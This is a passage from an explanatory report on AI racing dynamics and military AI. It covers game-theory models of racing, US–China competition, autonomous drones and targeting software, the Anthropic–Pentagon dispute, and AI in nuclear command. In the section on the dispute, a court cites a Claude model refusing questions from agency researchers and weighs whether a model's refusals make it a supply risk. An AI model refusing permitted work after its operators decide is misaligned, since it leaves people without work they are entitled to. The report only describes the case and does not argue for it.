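Some RAND analysts would rather reduce what a country has to fear from coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think an all-out race is a serious danger to the United States, and that belief in a huge and lasting prize for the winner drives it. They want to make the AI industry resilient enough to withstand trouble, inspired by the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A state whose missiles could survive a first strike had less need to fire early. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience to threats of preventive war, and would combine it with mutual restraint and reassurance.

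Resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, which relies on each side's projects staying vulnerable. A country that spread out its data centres and kept backups would be calmer in a crisis, but its rival would have fewer ways to stop it. Resilience also helps only if the winner's advantage has limits. It could let a country recover from a cyberattack or from losing its lead, but it would probably give the country very little extra time against the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner expects.

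## Are states in a race that none can leave alone?

Competition can lead to the feared outcome only if no state can leave the race on its own, even when its leaders think racing is dangerous. Game theory can show the conditions that would trap a state this way, but not whether the United States and China are trapped. There is less evidence that China is racing than American politicians usually suggest.

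### A model in which the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, which is the share of possible precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner took 70% of the possible precautions, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

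The model also includes a measure of how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team takes the precautions that serve it best given what the others are doing, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of a disaster is:

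1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how much they mind losing), and µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting precautions. If the result is negative, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. When e and µ are both 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e would reduce the two-team risk to zero.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning. A team that drops a precaution advances by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the missing precaution only does harm if that team wins, and with five teams it probably won't.

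More surprisingly, the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities. The more capable team always wins, but its lead determines how careful it can be, and with a close rival it takes almost no precautions. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard it was to build AI. Developers now publish test scores, so a company or government can see roughly how far behind it is. More secrecy might make the race safer in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it would also make trust harder to build.

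Extra teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first against many rivals.

The model has a single prize, which suits a race to superintelligence if the first country to build it would dominate all the others. It suits ordinary military AI less well, because an army's drones are still useful if they are second-best. *Against racing to AGI* reserves the word "race" for contests with a clear finishing line, and gives economic growth as an example of something that lacks one. The model also assumes that the teams agree on how dangerous it is to skip a precaution, but real governments may disagree about this.

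### Two states and a chance of catastrophe

An invented example shows how much depends on that agreement. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and neither gains on the other. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. (*Against racing to AGI* uses the same four payoffs in one of its tables, and warns that only their order means much.)

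The model can also include a catastrophe that leaves both states with −10, whoever caused it. Its probability is p if one state races and q if both do. When p is 2%, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × (−10) = 3.72. The same calculation gives the other results.

| | No catastrophe | p = 2%, q = 5% | p = 10%, q = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
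| Racing alone | 4 | 3.72 | 2.6 |
| Holding back while the other races | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.45 | −0.65 |

At the lower level of danger, each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (3.72 against 3) or races (0.45 against −0.2). So both race and get 0.45 each, though each would get 3 if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state still does better by breaking its promise.

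At the higher level, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 3 against 2.6). But it still does better by racing if its rival races (−0.65 against −1), so the two could settle into either restraint or a race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

The change comes when p passes 1 in 14, or about 7%. Just above that point, with p at 8% and q at 13%, a state should hold back only if it is at least 76% sure that its rival will too. With p at 10% and q at 15%, it needs to be only 47% sure.

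If a second racer added enough danger, a state could leave the race without trusting anyone. With p at 10% and q at 20%, joining a rival's race gives −1.2, worse than the −1 from staying out.

All this assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. If one believes the 2% and 5% figures and the other believes the 10% and 15% figures, the less worried government will race, and the other will race too because it can see that its rival is going to.

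### Enforcement or assurance

The kind of agreement governments need therefore depends on how great they think the danger is. If they think it is low, the agreement needs enforcement. In the 2% case, a penalty of 0.8 on any state that races would be enough, because racing would then be the worse choice whatever the other side did. If they think the danger is higher, they may only need assurance, meaning good reason to believe the other side is holding back.

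Assurance is harder than it sounds, because a government has to reassure its rival about companies as well as its own programmes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could do this, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Although a company, Google DeepMind, built it, Chinese military researchers saw it as evidence about the United States more broadly. The Pentagon has since awarded AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes it harder to persuade a rival that such companies are separate from the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that reassuring China would serve American interests, because it would help the United States avoid a preventive war that would do great harm to Americans too.

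The size of the prize also matters. If racing alone were worth 3.2 instead of 4, a state that trusted its rival would do better to hold back even at the lower level of danger (3 against 2.94). *Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to think the prize is smaller than people assume. Very advanced AI might defeat a country with only today's systems, but not one that was one step behind. Such a country can often catch up by copying the leader's methods or stealing its models.

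*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma and revises the payoffs as it argues, ending with a stag hunt. The payoff tables only record conclusions the paper has already argued for, so a reader who thinks the winner would dominate the world can restore the original payoffs. The paper does not take a position on whether a state should race if it were *certain* that its rival would. It argues instead that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so.

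People who doubt that superintelligence is near usually expect a smaller danger and a smaller prize, so they have no special reason to race towards it. People who believe in the prize but not the danger have the strongest reason to race.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who warns of flash wars, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race in the strict sense. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which rivals' military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military budgets normally grew by 4–5% a year after inflation, but in arms races, such as the one between the British and German navies before the First World War, they grew by more than 10% and sometimes by 20–25%.

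Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since their forces are roughly comparable and each plans with the other in mind. But spending on AI was far too small to meet the spending condition. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its budget. The summary of Scharre's October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez puts the share at roughly 1%.

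Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year before adjusting for inflation, well above Wallace's threshold. But his threshold applies to total military spending, and an extra $1 billion hardly changes a budget of more than $700 billion. The $800 million and Bloomberg's $5 billion also clearly don't count the same things. Spending on software is hard to separate from spending on the missile or aircraft that carries it.

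None of these figures covers 2026, and claims about Chinese spending often come from interested parties. For example, Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI while it was selling AI to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI.

Scharre now prefers to call the race an "adoption competition". He thinks the army that works out how to use a technology gains more than the one that gets it first, as happened with tanks and aircraft. If he is right, being first is worth less than in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and a country has less to lose by testing a weapon for another year.

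Scharre doesn't think this makes the competition safe. States can leave each other worse off without spending much. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both armies suffered more and neither gained much. He fears that the competition over speed could have a similar result. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions faster.

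Armies also cut corners on safety, as the model assumes, but a foreign rival isn't always the reason. The American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during its development and killed 30 service members. Investigators found that the programme, under pressure to keep to its schedule, had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. An agreement with China would not remove domestic deadlines like this one.

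### What China appears to want

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic of the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders want to spread AI through the economy and move away from low-cost exports. They say most of the government's influential advisers aren't convinced that human-level AI is close or that current methods will produce it.

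Chinese policy documents mostly support this. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. It is mainly about using AI in industry, and the most urgent problems it addresses are economic and demographic. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a country supposedly racing to build it first. The government has also made no concerted effort to concentrate the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably require.

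Other evidence points towards a race. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Abiri quotes Xi Jinping's instruction the following year to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build human-level AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of a 1 trillion yuan investment, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel warning counts against an argument in *Against racing to AGI* that the movement of talent between countries is a sign that no race is under way.

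China's restraint may also be partly due to a shortage of money and advanced chips. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. A country with less money and fewer advanced chips has good reason to concentrate on using AI, whatever its leaders would prefer. If this explains China's restraint, its priorities could change once it has enough chips.

Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether China is racing. Abiri points out that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from official statements and rule changes. Several publications agree that China isn't racing, but they largely repeat one person's reading of the evidence. *Against racing to AGI* and Rendall and colleagues both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote.

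Even if that reading is right, it concerns human-level AI and superintelligence, and an industrial strategy reveals very little about what the Chinese army is planning. According to Scharre, some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions. So some people in China have considered the competition over speed, and their government could join it without any interest in superintelligence. The case that China isn't racing to superintelligence is fairly good, but it gives little reason to worry less about drones and targeting software.

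### What Washington appears to want

American leaders talk about racing much more openly. The 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Under President Biden, officials calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", according to an Axios report quoted by Transformer. They acted on that aim by controlling chip exports.

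The present administration seems to have a different race in mind. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent human-level AI a distraction that events have proved wrong. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. A government with that aim wants to sell chips, including to China, whereas one that expected AI to become a decisive weapon would keep them at home. But the Action Plan also calls for the Defense Department to buy AI faster, so the military competition continues either way.

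Companies encouraged this way of thinking. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. The literature review *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports that critics think such talk exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

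A company can profit from a true warning, so these motives don't show that the warning is false. But they do mean that a company's warning needs independent support, which the 2017 claim evidently lacked.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the clearest race to human-level AI is between American companies. That would make it easier to stop than a race between states, which have no government above them. Congress could require OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to take the same precautions, and none of them would lose ground to the others. The United States might still lose some of its lead over China, but lawmakers could decide how much to give up for safety and begin without China's agreement.

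### How talk of a race could start one

Governments can end up in an unnecessary race even if they judge the danger correctly. In the invented example with p at 10% and q at 15%, each state should hold back if it is at least 47% sure the other will. If American officials begin 60% sure that China will hold back, but lobbying and speeches lower that to 40%, they will race. Chinese officials then have good reason to race too, and if they do, the lobbyists will seem to have been right.

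Rendall and colleagues say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story of a race takes hold. They cite an October 2025 NBC report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and that some Americans had noticed. Such talk might just be a response to advances in AI. But a Chinese official who hears American leaders promise global dominance could reasonably doubt that the United States would hold back if China did.

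Talk of a race also weakens people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

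## How far have militaries handed decisions to machines?

A military race would be much less dangerous if people kept making the important decisions. It is hard to find out whether they do, because armies keep their best systems secret and manufacturers exaggerate. An engineer who takes apart a captured drone can work out what its chip can do, but not how often soldiers let the drone choose a target. The evidence is strongest for software that recommends targets and for drones that steer themselves through the last seconds of an attack. There is much less evidence of machines that search for people to kill.

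### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have a practical reason to automate drones, because jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link just before a drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the drone flies this last stretch by itself. In the simplest version, the pilot still chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's computer then steers toward it.

Some drones appear to identify targets themselves. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, carries an Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the final phase of its flight. The paper's source is a 2023 study of the drone's foreign parts. Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, says Ukraine's Saker Scout can identify 64 kinds of military equipment and continue an attack after losing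 its GPS or radio signal. It also says Russia's V2U munition identifies targets without an operator.

The Saker Scout is hard to classify because it carries out a human decision if it attacks the tank its pilot picked out before the signal failed, but makes its own decision if it loses that tank and attacks a different one. The V2U is an autonomous weapon if it identifies targets and attacks them without anyone's approval. Vision of Humanity describes some Russian drones as fully autonomous, while Kempkey and colleagues think neither side has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms. Both could be right, but neither estimates how often a machine chooses the target.

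Ukraine's Avengers system finds targets but leaves the decision to attack to people. It scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, or one every 50 seconds, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister in 2024. However, people may never look at what the program misses.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's Lavender program flags people as suspected militants, and an analyst then approves or rejects each one as a target for an air strike. Vision of Humanity says the program flagged about 37,000 people and repeats the report that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers gave the story to journalists. The Israeli military says its analysts must check every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who studied automation bias in cadets, doubt that the checks lasted only seconds.

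At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, but nobody could weigh the evidence against a person in 20 seconds. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take more than 12,000 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in just over six weeks. So if the reports are accurate, the number of targets doesn't explain why the checks were so short.

If the analysts only glance at Lavender's recommendations before approving almost all of them, the army has delegated more of the decision to Lavender than to a drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot chose.

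### American planning and targeting

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System uses computer vision to find possible targets in satellite images. American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Vision of Humanity, they carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, an average of one every 48 seconds.

General-purpose models are now part of this work. Court filings from June 2026 revealed that American forces had used a government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, within Maven during the war. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Supported" might mean that it suggested targets or only summarised reports about them. The pace of the strikes doesn't show which, since many officers can work at once and planners may choose a war's first targets long before it starts.

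The Pentagon expects to delegate more decisions to AI. In April 2026 it approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it, Bloomberg revealed in a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates each action. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop instead. It adds that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023, that each side would automate because it expected the other to.

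In reply, the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", though the Pentagon can decide for itself which decisions are critical. This doesn't contradict the doctrine's new chapter, because the reply is about the present and the chapter is about the future.

### What is known about China

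There is far more public evidence about what China could build than about what its army has in service. Vision of Humanity summarises the case made by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked on military hardware at Airbus. In 2024 Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots, about nine times as many as American factories did. China also makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets that drone motors need. Urbanski thinks China's shrinking population gives it a reason to replace soldiers with machines, and the army already trains robots for combat in special centres.

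None of this shows that a Chinese weapon chooses its own targets. AI-powered robots still fail at nine out of ten everyday tasks, according to Stanford researchers, and China hasn't fought a war since 1979, so outsiders have had no chance to see its systems used in combat. China may delegate fewer decisions to machines than the United States does, or it may delegate more and hide it better. American officers who assume the worst have little evidence for it, but there is also little evidence to reassure them.

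### What American rules allow

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The rewritten version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines meant to make failures rarer and less harmful, but does not ban the weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits. Commanders must use such weapons with appropriate care and obey the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

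The directive also leaves out cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiments and was then a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that other policies cover them. The omission matters because cyber defence is one of the most likely places for a flash war to begin.

Official categories can understate what a weapon is able to do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the Pentagon fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely because of policy, although they could run fully autonomously. Only an order keeps these machines from taking over the decision, and commanders could withdraw it in an afternoon, whereas designing and buying a new weapon takes years.

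On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

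The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also favours speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls it "AI-First" and says it treats AI adoption as a race. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. American policy permits autonomous weapons, so the phrase appears to cover them.

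### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the new terms. It was one of four American companies that had signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In February 2026 newspapers reported that American forces had also used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then the leader of Venezuela.

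Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It said such surveillance violates fundamental rights, but its objection to the weapons was that today's best models aren't "reliable enough" for them. That leaves open whether it would accept fully autonomous weapons once the models improve.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government stop contractors from using the company's products. He did so formally on 3 March under two laws. By May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

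Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges disagreed about whether the law requires a supplier to have bad intentions, which nobody had proved Anthropic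 had.

In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and 17 former national security officials backed the request. They warned that the ruling would let any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The ruling still stood in mid-November, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned contractors that relying on Claude for government work was a legal risk.

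The dispute shows that a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within about two months, at least in part, with companies that competed for the same work. It isn't evidence that the Pentagon has put a language model in charge of a weapon. A general can reasonably object to a supplier's veto without planning to do what the supplier forbids, because soldiers may come to depend on software that its maker could restrict.

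The ruling also makes it harder to rely on military AI that refuses illegal orders, which might otherwise make a coup more difficult. If judges treat past refusals as evidence that a model is dangerous, its developer has a commercial reason to make it refuse less. Courts could distinguish a refusal to break the law from a refusal to follow a lawful order, but the developer can't be sure they will.

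### AI in nuclear command

No government has publicly said that it lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should keep that decision. But AI can influence much of the long process that leads to a launch order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired general who once ran the project that produced Maven, lists five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine. The Federation of American Scientists discussed possible uses of AI with more than 60 specialists in February 2026, and their suggestions cover all five functions.

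| Function | What it involves | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Following forces, possible targets and world events | Combine data from many sensors and warn of missile launches |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Draft and check plans and target lists |
| Decision-making | Assessing a situation and consulting about nuclear use | Advise the president and commanders |
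| Force management | Training, deploying and supplying nuclear forces | Help with training, supplies and deployment |
| Force direction | Carrying out or cancelling an order | Anything from keeping communications open to launching automatically |

The specialists thought that using AI to advise decision-makers could be extremely risky, and that uses such as weapons research were probably less so. One also defended slower decisions, because hours of talking to a rival through diplomats can calm a crisis. The Pentagon, by contrast, generally wants AI so that it can decide faster.

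Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into it. Six months later the Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was already in parts of it. Kimball (2026) says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add more, though he doesn't name a particular system. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as nuclear command, such as whether a program that sorts satellite images for a warning centre is part of it or ordinary intelligence work.

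Conventional and nuclear decisions are hard to separate because they depend on much of the same information. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. Shanahan worries that leaders won't know when AI has shaped what they are told. For example, an analyst might ask a language model to summarise reports of ship movements. A colleague then uses the summary to judge an enemy's intentions, and the president reads that judgement without learning that AI was involved.

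Small error rates can add up. Suppose a briefing depends on five programs, and each introduces a serious error 2% of the time. If nobody catches the errors, the briefing has about a 10% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵). Someone who judged the briefing by testing only one program would underestimate its error rate by a factor of about five.

Kimball fears that conventional strikes planned by AI could hit sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. A targeting program might rate a command bunker as valuable without factoring in that the enemy also uses it to control nuclear missiles. Kimball says India launched an attack of this kind in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he doesn't describe the target or explain AI's role.

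### The Soviet dead hand

The nearest precedent for automating a nuclear launch is the Soviet "dead hand", officially called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American attack could kill them before they ordered a retaliation. By most accounts, they would have switched the system on during a crisis. It would then use sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio the launch order to the missiles below.

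Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without people and rejected it. The system they built followed fixed rules and contained no AI in the modern sense. A machine determined when the officers got their authority, and the officers would then decide whether to use it. Accounts differ on how free they would have been to refuse.

The dead hand may also have reduced one risk of a mistaken war. Leaders who knew their country would retaliate even if they died had less reason to launch at the first warning, and could wait to find out whether it was false. A government could make the same argument for an AI version. But it would be relying on the machine when sensors and communications are most likely to fail, and it could never test the whole system realistically.

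### Smaller wars as proving grounds

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues study other conflicts, including civil wars and a great power's war against a smaller country, as in Ukraine. They consider it "close to certain" that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. In Ukraine, development cycles have shrunk from years to months.

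The lessons also spread to other countries. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones in Russia. Experience with Iranian designs in Ukraine has helped improve weapons that later went to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Most of this concerns drones in general, so it is better evidence that military technology spreads than that militaries are giving machines more decisions.

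Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that any of this makes a great-power war more likely, calling such an effect "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". In Ukraine, cheap drones inflict very heavy losses on massed tank attacks, which helps defenders. Arms races also don't reliably lead to war.

The paper also argues that war pressures governments to deploy AI before it is reliable. Its summary calls this claim "plausible but highly conditional", while a later section calls it "plausible and likely".

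The summary's wording fits the argument better. The pressure exists only if making AI safer also makes it slower or less capable, and if governments at war accept that trade-off. Kempkey and colleagues admit that the opposite could happen, since a failure in battle can be disastrous and commanders may prefer weapons they know will work. They call their discussion of loss of control speculative and decline to quantify it.

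A long war might also lead a weak state to replace the officials and officers it has lost with AI. Kempkey and colleagues find this plausible, but it would cause the harm they fear only if such states could get highly capable AI. Elsewhere in the paper they give probabilities, but only for whether a risk rises, not for how much.

In the war in Ukraine, an army can tolerate unreliable drones because they are cheap, and if one loses its target, the army can send another. That makes it easy to experiment, and soldiers soon learn which designs work. Experimenting with command software is riskier, because a single bad recommendation could send a brigade to the wrong place. An army used to deploying drones before they are ready could make a serious mistake by treating its command software the same way.

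### Slow deliveries and fast approvals

Militaries often fail to get the machines they announce. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and other systems by August 2025. It had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then.

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 may also take time. A four-star officer would lead it, as with the American commands for the Pacific and for space. But National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* points out that it remains a concept. Hegseth has asked for a path to creating it by October 2027, the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of its spending powers may need a new law. In early December the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up the plan, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term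 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Other orders show more haste. Two days before he announced the command, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. Officials who reject a request must explain why in writing, but those who approve one don't have to, which makes approval easier. Still, these weapons mostly attack machines, and Hegseth presumably wrote the memo because approvals had been slow.

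Late deliveries are only weak evidence that people will keep control, because software can still spread quickly and the Pentagon can still change its policy on weapons already capable of operating autonomously.

US Army guidance from 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, by the 2028 fiscal year. If these systems arrive late, or need a person to approve every shot, the army will be delegating decisions to machines more slowly than the Pentagon's language suggests.

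## Could military AI become part of infrastructure that cannot be switched off?

An army that delegates a decision to a machine can take it back as long as people are still able to make that decision. Taking it back becomes very difficult once the machine is embedded in military infrastructure, but writers on AI risk assert such embedding more often than they argue for it. For example, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, says AI companies are becoming "both architects and instruments of global security". He doesn't explain why a government would be unable to stop using their products.

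Military AI could become entangled with civilian infrastructure in four ways:

- Armies run their software on commercial clouds and AI models that civilians also use.
- Companies put AI into the control systems of power, water and transport.
- Automated programs defend those systems against hackers.
- States place intruders in a rival's networks before a war.

Some evidence supports each one, but much of it concerns civilian AI or hacking that needs no AI. The idea that they will combine into military AI that nobody can remove is still conjecture.

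### Clouds that armies share with banks

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region. A customer with data copied across two randomly chosen zones had a one-in-three chance of losing both. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

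Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud facilities in Bahrain and the UAE disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but it didn't disclose whether the strikes affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026) reports that, according to Iranian state media, Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the American military. Another strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain about a month later. It came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, according to Pattanaik (2026) in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*.

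If the Iranian explanation is true, civilians lost services partly because they shared a provider with an army. This doesn't show that the army couldn't manage without the provider. Systems in the same data centre also don't have to be shut down together, since the Pentagon could shut down its own copy of a model while a bank's programs kept running.

The Pentagon quickly replaced Anthropic for at least some of the work, which is evidence against lock-in to one company's model. But replacing one model with another is easier than doing without any. A government might also hesitate to withdraw a model with a dangerous fault if hospitals, banks and the army all used it, because withdrawal would disrupt all of them at once. AI could plausibly become hard to switch off in this way, but nobody has documented a case.

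### AI in power stations and waterworks

"Operational technology" is the engineering term for the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) gives advice from nine agencies in seven countries on adding AI to these computers. CISA is the American agency that helps protect infrastructure from cyberattack.

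The models closest to the machinery are mostly used to detect early signs of a fault or predict when a part will need maintenance. Some controllers also run small models that balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state. Companies typically use large language models in their business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

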